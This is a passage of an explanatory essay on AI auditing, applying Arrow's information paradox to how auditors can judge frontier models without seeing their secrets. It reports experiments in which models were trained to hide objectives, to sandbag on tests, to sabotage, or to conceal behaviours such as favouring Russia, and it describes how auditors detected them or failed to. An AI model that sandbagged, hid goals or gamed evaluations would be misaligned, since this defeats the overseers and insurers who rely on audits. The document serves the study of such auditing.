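# Why evaluating an AI model requires revealing it, and how auditors can work around that

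## Why does judging a model require seeing what its owner wants to hide?

In an AI audit, outsiders examine an AI model or the company that built it. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, from developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Developers make claims about these models, for instance that a model will refuse to help with a cyberattack. Customers, insurers, regulators and the public have to decide how far to believe these claims, but very few of them can check. An auditor can check for them, but much of the evidence is inside the model and in the records of how the developer made it, and the developer has commercial reasons to keep both private.

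Economists identified the same problem in markets for information long before AI audits existed. They call it the disclosure problem, or Arrow's information paradox, after the economist Kenneth Arrow. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they see it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay for it.

### Arrow's paradox

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) concluded that a competitive market would probably spend too little on research, partly because information is hard to sell. He wrote that "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then the purchaser has it without having paid.

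A car does not raise this problem, because the buyer can test-drive it and bring it back, and the dealer still has a car to sell. Information costs almost nothing to copy, and Arrow pointed out that a single purchaser who copies it can end the seller's monopoly. A buyer also cannot truly return information, because he still knows it after handing back the document. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a game-theory paper, treats this inability to forget as central to the paradox. Software may avoid the problem. In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) built a simulated market in which software agents inspect information for a buyer and can then forget it. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) formally models a similar mechanism.

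A seller can refuse to show anything. The buyer then has to go by what similar information has been worth in the past, as Arrow noted, and will offer an average price. Sellers whose information is better than average are underpaid and leave the market, which economists call adverse selection. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, see the same danger in the market for AI models, because a careful developer pays for its precautions while a careless one can make the same claims for less.

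### From a sale to an audit

Suppose a developer says its new model has no hidden harmful goal, meaning one that the model conceals by behaving well in tests and then pursues in use. An insurer that is about to cover businesses relying on the model wants to know whether this is true. The insurer has reason to be wary. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harm from their policies altogether because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and poorly understood, and expect audits to supply the data needed to price cover for these risks.

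The developer is in the position of Arrow's seller, and the auditor inspects the model. To make its decision, the insurer needs only the audit's verdict, not the evidence behind it. In a sale of information, a buyer who inspects the goods has already acquired them. In an audit, one party can inspect and another can rely on the result, so only the auditor needs to see the secrets. Companies already accept this arrangement elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues mention financial auditors, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers (specialists whom a firm hires to attack its own computer systems) as people who see sensitive material under controlled terms.

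An audit is therefore the easier case, but the auditor still remembers what it saw, and the insurer has to accept a conclusion whose grounds it cannot see. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this asks for too much trust at present. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but Cotra argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark (a standard test of whether a model behaves as people intend) may only mean that training taught the model to game the benchmark. In her view, the field cannot develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgment. The insurer's question falls in this immature area, so a bare "true" from the auditor would be much weaker evidence than a signature on a set of accounts. The insurer would be wise to ask also for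 the auditor's reasoning and a description of what the auditor saw.

Developers also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to competition. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that a developer may hide its training data to protect itself from copyright claims or from the discovery that it mishandled people's data. Outsiders can hardly tell these motives from commercial ones, because a developer hiding bad news can also cite trade secrets.

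Even an honest summary can reassure readers more than the full text would. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and gave a private version to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's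 early warning threshold. If 1.97 is right, the public wording was accurate, but only readers of the private version could know how close the figure was to two.

If a developer refuses all access without giving an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, that is, count the refusal against the claim.

### What an auditor can look at

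A trained model's core is its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted until the model does its job, and anyone who copies them has the model. As the model processes an input, it also computes activations, intermediate values that researchers can search for signs of what is going on inside. The usual scheme sorts access by how much of these internals an auditor can see. The first three rows below follow *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The last row covers evidence outside the model, which *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) calls outside-the-box access.

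| Access | What the auditor sees | What the insurer's auditor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, sometimes with the model's written-out reasoning | Put the model in tempting situations and watch what it does |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as certain activations or the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Notice answers that the model nearly gave |
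| White-box | All internals, including the weights, with the ability to retrain the model | Search the activations for traces of a goal, or retrain the model to see whether other behaviour surfaces |
| Outside the model | Training data, code, logs, internal documents and test results | Check whether training could have rewarded such a goal, and whether the developer's own staff found signs of one |

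The definitions of these terms vary. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means seeing the prompts and logs of a running system but none of the model's internals, which is the access a business has when it uses somebody else's model. A reader who finds the phrase in an audit report therefore needs a list of what the auditor saw. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often work from black-box access (the top row of the table), while internal teams may see everything, and competition is making companies share less about their data and the design of their models.

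Testing a model can be more useful to an auditor than seeing the secrets of how it was trained. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare what an auditor could learn from the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the finished one. They consider the training procedure the most likely of the four to expose trade secrets, but an auditor can learn little about the finished model from the procedure alone, because the same procedure can produce very different models. Tests on the finished model show directly how it behaves, and they argue that black-box access is "more than enough" in many cases. They compare it to a crash test, which shows how a car performs without anyone inspecting every component. An auditor can establish from outputs alone whether a hiring model disadvantages applicants of one race, or how badly a model does on unusual cases.

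So it is only partly true that judging a model requires revealing it. An auditor can answer many questions about what a model does just by staging the relevant situations. Revealing the model matters more for the insurer's question, because a model with a hidden goal might give good answers whenever the questions looked like a test, so good answers would be weak evidence that it has no such goal. Experiments would have to show how much the verdict improves with deeper access, and on which questions.

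### How a secret gets out

The most obvious way for a model to leak is for someone to copy its weights. Bucknall and colleagues in early 2025 put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models in the tens of millions of dollars, and a thief who copies the weights gets the product of that spending for the price of some storage. Thieves can also steal documents and test results, from the auditor's computers as well as the developer's. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models. Two months after that theft, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information and considered both incidents near-misses.

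Someone can also infer a model's secrets from its outputs, without receiving any files. Charnock and colleagues describe how an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to words can work out details of its size and architecture. Ordinary outputs also reveal information about the model. Cen and colleagues point out that unlimited queries would in theory let someone fully reconstruct any model, and suggest that a cap on queries may be appropriate.

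Auditors can also pass on what they remember, even if they never wrote it down. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who reviews several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Arrow noticed something similar in 1962, when he listed the movement of staff between firms among the ways information spreads. Encryption can't stop auditors from remembering what they saw, so a developer can only limit what each auditor sees or bind the auditor by contract.

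Finally, the auditor's published report can reveal what the owner wants to hide. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not making all safety-relevant information public: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The second reason mattered a great deal when METR assessed how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that it could hardly describe some of the cuts without revealing what they covered.

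### Five tests for any arrangement

Escrow, clean rooms, secure hardware and auditors who work inside the company are all attempts to let someone judge a model without coming to possess it. They can be compared on five questions:

1. How deep can the auditor look, both into the model and into the records around it?
2. What can leak: a copy, an inference from outputs, a memory, or a passage in the published report?
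3. Is the model that the auditor tested the one in use?
4. Are the auditor's own tests protected from the developer?
5. Who decides what gets published?

How deeply an auditor can examine a model limits what the verdict can establish. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which typically takes a few weeks, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements and cannot detect intentional concealment. An insurer given such a verdict on whether a model has hidden goals would mostly be relying on the developer's word.

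The third question arises because the version of a model that scores best in a safety test may not be the version that sells best. A developer could submit one and release the other. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the company's cars recognised the official emissions test from clues such as the steering wheel's position, and let the emission controls underperform the rest of the time. An AI developer could cheat more easily, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the model itself. Giving each version an arbitrary identification number would partly solve the problem without revealing anything about the model's design. Somebody would still have to verify that the number belongs to the model in use, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to do this from their second level upwards. The insurer's policy covers harm from the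 model its clients use, so a verdict on any other version is of little use to it.

Auditors have secrets too, which is why Bucknall and colleagues speak of mutual privacy. In their definition, *P* is the set of everything the developer wants to keep from the auditor, and *R* is the set of everything the auditor requires from the developer. A privacy problem exists whenever *P* ∩ *R* is not empty, that is, whenever the auditor needs at least one thing the developer wants to hide. The problem becomes mutual when the developer also requires something the auditor wants to hide, which happens easily. A developer wants assurance that the auditor is staying within agreed bounds and keeping material safe. The simplest way to get it is to watch the auditor work, but that exposes the test questions. If those questions end up in training data, later scores no longer show how well the model handles problems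 that weren't in its training data. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, held back their fully private questions when they tested OpenAI's o3 model and used a "semi-private" set instead. In the insurer's case, the auditor might devise situations that would reveal a hidden goal, and a developer that had seen them could train the model to behave well in only those situations.

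Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version for everyone else. Anthropic's agreement with METR let the company redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers therefore learned more than they would have from unmarked redactions, but they could not check the reasoning.

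A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic for the unredacted text. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers advance faster. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that even if there were reasons not to publish the material, Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

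## What can a seller do when showing the goods gives them away?

A company can refuse to show a secret, as Anthropic did when the committee asked for METR's unredacted text. Refusing protects the secret but rules out any deal or verdict that depends on seeing it. Economists have studied this choice mainly through inventors who want to sell an idea. They ask when an inventor does best to keep the idea secret, and under what conditions she would benefit from revealing it.

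### Why silence pays best

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) begins with a simple model. An inventor has an idea that would be worth ω if an investor backed it. On her own she can realise only a fraction of that value, α₀, perhaps because she has no factory. The investor cannot tell what the idea is worth and will not pay without seeing some of it, so the inventor discloses an amount *d*, between nothing and ω. The investor can then pay a price *P* for what he has seen, or use it without paying.

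| | Inventor receives | Investor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Investor pays | *P* + α₀(ω − *d*) | *d* − *P* |
| Investor takes it without paying | α₀(ω − *d*) | *d* |

For any price above zero, *d* is more than *d* − *P*, so the investor takes the idea without paying. The inventor foresees this and expects to receive only α₀(ω − *d*), which shrinks as *d* grows. She therefore does best by disclosing nothing, which leaves her with α₀ω and the investor with nothing.

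Suppose ω is 100 and α₀ is 0.4. The inventor makes 40 if she stays silent. If she discloses half the idea, the investor takes 50 and she makes 20 from the rest. If she discloses all of it, he gets 100 and she gets nothing. So she stays silent, and both lose their share of the 60 that a deal would have added. An equal split of that 60 would have left her with 70 and him with 30.

Value is lost when the inventor stays silent, not when the investor steals the idea. If the investor took the whole idea, the wrong person would profit, but the idea would still produce its full value of 100. Punishing theft therefore creates new value only if it persuades inventors to disclose their ideas.

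Stephenson and colleagues give the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. Once he had shown his clock to claim the reward, he could not threaten to take the design back, and officials kept changing the conditions. He waited forty years for his money, and got it only after King George III stepped in.

### What happens when nobody can inspect

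The model assumes that the investor won't buy without seeing the goods first. Buying blind can lead to adverse selection. George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons", American slang for bad cars, explains how the problem gets worse over time. When the owners of good used cars leave the market, the average car on sale is worse, so the price falls and more owners leave.

How far the market shrinks depends on how much sellers can make on their own. Suppose the values of ideas are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and investors offer the average, 50. If α₀ is 0.4, even the inventor with the best idea accepts, because she would make only 40 alone, so investors can buy ideas without seeing them. If α₀ is 0.8, inventors whose ideas are worth more than 62.5 do better alone and leave. The average value of the remaining ideas falls to about 31, more inventors leave, and this continues until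 no idea of any value is on sale.

People with worthless ideas make this much worse, because anyone can claim to have an invention. If nine sellers in ten have nothing, the average value of what sellers offer is 5. Even with α₀ at 0.4, every inventor whose idea is worth more than 12.5 then leaves, and the ideas still on sale are worth less than 0.1 on average. An investor in such a market needs a way to tell sellers apart before paying.

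### Revealing everything and threatening to tell a rival

In the baseline model, the inventor has no leverage over the investor once she has disclosed her idea. *Expropriation and inventions* (Anton and Yao, 1994) gives her some by adding a competing buyer. She shows one firm the whole idea for free. The firm now knows what the idea is worth and could use it without paying, but she can still take it to the competitor. A firm earns more from an invention that it alone has, so the first firm pays her to keep quiet. Anton and Yao call this their blackmail model in a later survey, *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (2005).

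The first firm will pay only if it believes the inventor would otherwise tell its competitor. Anton and Yao argue that she would, because the competitor would pay for the idea too. Spite might be reason enough if the firm paid her nothing, but it doesn't explain what she would do if the firm offered her a small sum. Suppose the invention earns 100 for a single owner, and 30 for each of two firms that both have it. The competitor would then pay up to about 30 for the idea, so the first firm has to offer roughly as much. It keeps about 70, instead of the 30 it would make if the competitor also had the idea.

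The inventor in the earlier example, who could make 40 alone, would turn down 30. The blackmail route suits people who can do little with an idea themselves, including those with almost no money. It fails if competition between the two firms would wipe out their profits, because the competitor would then have no reason to pay.

### Revealing part and posting a bond

An inventor can also show part of the idea and sell the rest. Anton and Yao (2002), in *The Sale of Ideas*, mention trade-show prototypes that visitors may not take apart. But an inventor who has already shown everything she knows can pretend to be holding something back. Anton and Yao's solution is a bond, money that the inventor forfeits if the buyer's product does not succeed.

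In their model, two firms are trying to develop the same product, and a firm earns a prize only if it alone succeeds. Suppose the prize is 100 and each firm has a 20% chance of success using only its own knowledge. An inventor's know-how would raise a firm's chance to 60%. If the firms already knew that, they would bid 40 for the know-how.

Suppose she can put up a bond of 10. In equilibrium, she publicly discloses enough to raise both firms' chances of success to 40%, and the firms bid for the rest. The winning bidder promises her about 73.3 if it alone succeeds, and she pays it 10 otherwise. It has a 60% chance of succeeding and the other firm has a 60% chance of failing, so the probability that it alone succeeds is 0.36. The contract is therefore worth 0.36 × 73.3 − 0.64 × 10 = 20 to her, half of what her know-how would have sold for if buyers had known its value.

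A weaker inventor, whose know-how gives a firm only a 40% chance of success, could disclose all of it and pretend to have more. A firm that believed her would have only a 24% chance of succeeding alone, and the same contract would be worth 10 to her. She can also earn 10 by being honest, so she gains nothing by bluffing.

The size of the bond determines how much the stronger inventor has to give away:

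| Bond | Each firm's chance after her public disclosure | Her expected income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60%, because she discloses everything | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 20 |
| 20 | 20%, because she discloses nothing useful | 40 |

In general, her share of the full value is *B*/(*aV*), where *B* is the bond, *a* is a firm's chance of success without her, and *V* is the prize. Inventors without money do badly under this arrangement, but those who own legal rights to part of an idea can sell that part first and use the proceeds as a bond when they sell the rest (Anton and Yao 2005).

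### Results, reputation and go-betweens

A seller could try to avoid disclosure by agreeing to be paid only if the product succeeds, but a buyer who has not seen the idea would then owe money even if the seller contributed nothing to the success. Anton and Yao expect such contracts to pay sellers little where many of them have nothing to offer and little money to put at risk. The parties could instead tie payment to the knowledge the seller shares, but a court would struggle to establish who told whom what, especially if the buyer might have worked it out alone.

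The same difficulty weakens confidentiality agreements. *Attracting Skeptical Buyers* (Anton and Yao, 2008) cites a survey of 243 corporations in which nearly half would not look at an unsolicited idea until the inventor had waived confidentiality. Companies developing something similar fear lawsuits over their own work. In Anton and Yao's model, an inventor with a strong idea may sign the waiver to get a buyer to look at it. Inventors with weaker ideas then sign too, because insisting on confidentiality would identify their ideas as weaker and put buyers off.

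Reputation can protect an inventor without a contract. EIX, a website about entrepreneurship, describes interviews with 14 technology founders and investors in the US and Europe. Founders did not regard theft of their ideas by a large corporate investor as the biggest risk, because they thought big companies feared the damage to their reputations if the theft became known. But *Conditional Recall* points out that this protection depends on accurate monitoring and on people who care about future dealings. An investor who quietly borrows one element of an idea may never face consequences.

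An inventor can also show the idea to someone who can judge it but would gain less from stealing it. In their 2005 survey, Anton and Yao suggest venture capitalists for this role. They also describe a model by Biais and Perotti in which a project needs the approval of two experts. An expert who wanted to steal the idea would still need the other's opinion before investing in it. Asking for that opinion would reveal that the first assessment was favourable, and the second expert could then take the idea instead.

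### How often the problem stops a deal

Young technology firms are a good place to study this problem because, as Hallen, Katila and Rosenberger note in *How Do Social Defenses Work?*, they badly need outside resources and others can easily take what they have. Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, examined 1,646 start-ups that received funding in the 1990s. Where legal protection for inventions was weak, a corporation was less likely to invest in a start-up whose invention targeted the corporation's own industry, but where protection was strong, it was more likely to do so. This reversal fits Arrow's argument well, because a corporation in the same industry is well placed both to help a start-up and to copy it.

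The study does not show how much value the problem destroys. All the start-ups had already raised money, so the sample leaves out inventors who told nobody about their inventions and got no funding. (Stephenson and colleagues wrongly describe the start-ups as still seeking money.) Dushnitsky and Shaver also infer the founders' fear of imitation from the pattern of deals.

Other evidence suggests that corporate investors take less than founders might fear. Global Venturing (2018) reported on research that found that start-ups learned a significant amount from their corporate investors, while negligible technological knowledge flowed the other way. This suggests that theft is not routine, but the research covers only start-ups that accepted corporate investment. If founders avoid the corporations most likely to copy them, or accept investment but guard their best knowledge, little knowledge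 would reach investors even where the disclosure problem is serious.

Some legal scholars think that Arrow's readers overstate the paradox. Michael Burstein, who discussed his article *Exchanging Information Without Intellectual Property* on a Technology Liberation Front (2012) podcast, argues that a seller can divide information up instead of handing over or hiding all of it. The seller can control who learns each part and rely on contracts or the norms of a trade. In his examples from software and biotechnology, inventors find money and partners this way, often with little help from patents or copyright. Another law professor, Oskar Liivak, describes Arrow's article as central to the usual case for patents, because people think it rules out a purely market-based solution.

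Anton and Yao's work supports Burstein on this point, because it tries to explain why inventors disclose ideas with little or no legal protection, and so assumes that some do. But disclosure has a price in their models, where the inventor with a bond of 10 sells her know-how for half its value. Burstein's examples show that trade without property rights is possible, but not how many inventors accept a poor deal or never try to sell.

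### Which of these work for an audit

An auditor has much less use for the secret than Arrow's buyer does. An investor with a factory can turn an idea into a product, while most auditors could not build a frontier model even if they knew how. They could try to sell what they had learned to a rival developer, but the rival would want to see it before paying, so the auditor would then face Arrow's paradox too. A rival is more likely to get the secret by hiring the auditor.

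This makes a bond from the auditor a promising safeguard. Suppose a secret is worth 100 to the developer, an auditor could make 5 by leaking it, and the developer would catch one leak in four. A bond of more than 20 would make a deliberate leak unprofitable, even though the developer would lose five times that amount. The bond would do less to prevent careless leaks, and a small nonprofit might not be able to afford it.

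The developer could also post a bond to signal that its claims are true. In the insurer's case, it could agree to pay the first $10 million of any insurance claim arising from a hidden harmful goal. A developer that knew of such a goal might be only slightly more reluctant to sign. If the goal had a 1% chance of causing visible harm during the policy, the promise would cost $100,000 on average, which may be a small price for launching on time. Anton and Yao's bond works because the market soon shows whether a product has succeeded. Bonds and payment by results therefore suit claims that experience will quickly test, such as how often a model gives customers wrong answers. They are weak evidence about rare or delayed disasters, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the developer can pay.

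Reputation also applies to AI audits. An auditor depends on developers for access, and one proven leak could end its business, so it has a strong reason to keep their secrets. But that dependence also gives it a reason to go easy on the companies it judges. Reputation also does little to stop an auditor from passing on know-how without noticing, because nobody else is likely to notice either.

The threat to reveal the secret to a rival does not work for a developer in an audit. Anton and Yao's inventor can make it because she does not sell the final product, so she loses nothing if a second firm succeeds. A developer that gave its secrets to a competitor would damage its own business. The threat also would not worry the auditor, who has no monopoly to protect. Only the auditor could use such a threat effectively, to demand money from the developer, and their contract has to rule that out.

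Partial disclosure is harder to apply to AI audits. In Anton and Yao's model, what an inventor discloses sets a minimum on what she knows. If she has disclosed enough to give a firm a 40% chance, she must know at least that much. Reassuring test results don't set a minimum on a model's safety, because a developer can show nine good results and withhold a bad one. So the auditor, not the developer, has to choose which part to see.

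Showing even a small part of the goods can give away a lot. Stephenson and colleagues point out that during the Second World War, merely announcing a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped competing programmes avoid dead ends. Anthropic defended its cuts to METR's assessment on similar grounds.

Stephenson and colleagues also warn that a buyer who checks only selected properties may not know which ones matter. For example, a buyer who learns that something can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol may think it is a forklift when it is an elephant. They propose letting software inspect the whole idea inside a secure enclave. A human auditor who sees only part of the evidence can make the same mistake as the buyer. If a developer had trained its model on transcripts of earlier safety tests, an auditor who did not know the transcripts existed would not think to ask for them.

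## How much must an auditor see to reach a sound verdict?

Since anything an auditor sees can leak, developers and regulators need to know how much better a verdict gets when the auditor sees more. Most experiments measuring this are from 2025 and 2026.

### The argument for looking inside

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued that a model's outputs alone give an auditor poor grounds for a verdict. In most outside audits of leading models at the time, auditors had access to little else. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors test the ones they think of and can easily miss a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. They also cannot test the model separately from the filters around it.

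Casper and colleagues list ten techniques for testing a model. Four need only queries, a fifth needs next-word probabilities, and the other five need the model's internals or the ability to retrain it. An auditor could use all ten through an interface that never lets anyone copy the weights.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) called black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and left open which audits need more. They pointed out that it carries fewer risks than deeper access, and argued that its results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. That is true only if the developer passes on the model's real answers.

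Both papers compare what auditors can do with each kind of access, but having more techniques available does not prove that auditors reach better verdicts. To test whether they do, researchers plant a secret in a model so that they already know what an auditor should find.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored during training, then trained it further to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed could only query the model, while a team that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

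This is good evidence that access can decide the outcome, but it comes from one model and four teams. It also does not show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, which matters because a developer might be willing to share only one of them.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues vary the auditor's resources one at a time. In place of a human auditor, they train a probe, a small neural network, to do the auditor's job from whatever information it is given. The three resources are how far into the model the probe has access, how many of the model's answers it receives, and how large it is, which represents the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's output. Higher levels add the numerical scores behind that output, then the activations of the hidden layers (the stages of computation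 between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output.

They run every combination of resources 64 times and draw curves through the combinations that perform equally well. These curves show how much of one resource makes up for having less of another, for example how many extra queries make up for not seeing the internals. The amount differed greatly across the three audits they tried.

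**Fairness gaps.** The fairness gap of a model *f* is the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people:

Δ = | E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 0] |

Here *A* marks which group a person belongs to, and E stands for the average. If a hiring model recommends 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with a wide range of gaps and used probes to estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. Extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the models' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on a model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

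A dishonest developer could answer an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. In this experiment, the substitute input was similar to the real one but produced the opposite answer, and the probe had to detect the swapped responses. Goyal and colleagues measured the probe's performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen swapped response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance.

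Probes given only the model's yes-or-no answers scored 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. On average, the numerical score behind the answer added 0.08, and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it retained traces of the input that later layers had lost. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, so a typical probe with access to every layer still ranked about three in ten pairs in the wrong order.

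An auditor could avoid this problem by running the model on its own computers, where the developer cannot swap anything, but the auditor would then have the weights.

**Lies.** The last task used four large language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers took transcripts from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies, in which a hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the instruction. Its average AUROC depended on both access and data:

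| Transcripts to learn from | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Using thirty times as many transcripts therefore helped slightly less than seeing one hidden layer. Nearly all the benefit of seeing hidden layers came from the one nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. This is encouraging for a developer that wants to reveal as little as possible. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

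The averages hide large differences between models. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access raised the score by 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral's model. Mistral's model was also the only one for which more transcripts could make up for a lack of access to internals. A regulator that set an access rule by testing Gemma would probably give auditors of Mistral's model too little access.

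The probes did worse on kinds of lie they had not trained on. With all the data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on others. In one of these other kinds, a model chose a different answer under pressure than it gave in neutral conditions, and the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts often slightly lowered scores on new kinds of lie, and deeper access sometimes did too. Goyal and colleagues think the probes were learning details of one type of lie, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive.

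Even a score of 0.98 can mislead when lies are rare. A detector with that score might catch 90% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. If one reply in a thousand is a lie, the detector will flag about 55 honest replies for every lie it catches.

The fairness and swapping results come from tiny models that take five numbers as input and have three hidden layers, so they cannot show how much each layer of a frontier model would reveal. The researchers also trained the probes on more than a thousand similar models for which they knew the right answers, and nobody has a thousand frontier models with known faults. A model that lies because someone told it to is a poor substitute for one with a hidden goal of its own. The experiments tested only reading activations, not retraining the model or studying its training data, which one of the successful teams in the 2025 game could do.

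Goyal and colleagues hope that auditors and developers can use exchange rates to negotiate. A developer that will not show internals could offer more queries or computing time instead. Charnock and colleagues are more sceptical. They accept that deeper access can partly make up for a short audit, but they do not think that one aspect of access can generally replace another. For instance, even an auditor with the full training data may find it very hard to detect a backdoor from outputs.

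These positions are compatible. An auditor learns a little about a hiring model's fairness gap from every answer, so enough answers will show how large the gap is. But if a model has a backdoor, the auditor learns nothing about it from the model's answers until someone happens to use the trigger. Queries are therefore a good substitute for access only when the fault shows up in ordinary outputs.

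### When the model conceals something

The insurer's question about a hidden harmful goal is of the second type. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest test of this question in a realistic audit, a game that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran with outside partners. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless.

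One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. Unlike the exercise by Marks and colleagues, this one included innocent models, and the team gave some of them odd but harmless habits. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging. They had the weights of all five, but in the first phase they could not retrain the models. After 160 person-hours they had judged one of the five correctly, whereas random guessing would have got 2.5 right on average. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three innocent models was sandbagging, and they called one of the real sandbaggers "the only model that should be deployed".

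The team relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, although it could also inspect the models' internals. Its deception probes gave a strong and correct warning about the model it wanted to deploy, but the team did not trust the probes enough to act on it. It had some reason for doubt, because the same kind of probe raised false alarms over the harmless habits of other models. One of the innocent models was in effect a copy of a small model that the team already had as a trusted reference, but the team still found its behaviour suspicious because they had expected a more capable model.

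In the second phase the team had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. Its best technique was to train a model on one correct answer to a test question and see whether its score on the whole test jumped. This exposed the sandbagger the team had wanted to deploy, bringing the team's tally to two out of five. The team now had enough access, but it ran out of time before trying the technique on every test. Taylor and colleagues later found that the technique would have raised the other sandbagger's score by 35 percentage points on the one test where that model was underperforming.

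Retraining sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, by 10 points in one case, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. But it always brought out the full performance of the sandbagging models. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack can therefore retrain it and measure what it can do, without deciding whether it was holding back before. That doesn't help the insurer much, since the insurer wants to know whether the model was hiding its ability.

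The results of the game may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. The first team trained the models directly to sandbag, as a malicious developer might, and models that came to sandbag by accident could be easier to catch. But retraining may work less well on a model that sandbags because of its own goals. The game had only one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice round, which is too few to calculate a reliable error rate.

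Anthropic had better results auditing models that did not hide their behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company but did not train them to conceal it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not accuse either of the two innocent models. The two exercises differ in many ways, so concealment may not explain all of the difference in results. But when auditing methods have been tested only on models that sabotage openly, a finding of no sabotage gives little assurance that a model isn't doing it secretly.

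### Why better access can produce worse verdicts

Auditing games with human auditors are slow, and nobody can replay one after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They gave each of 56 versions of an open model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained each version not to admit to its behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

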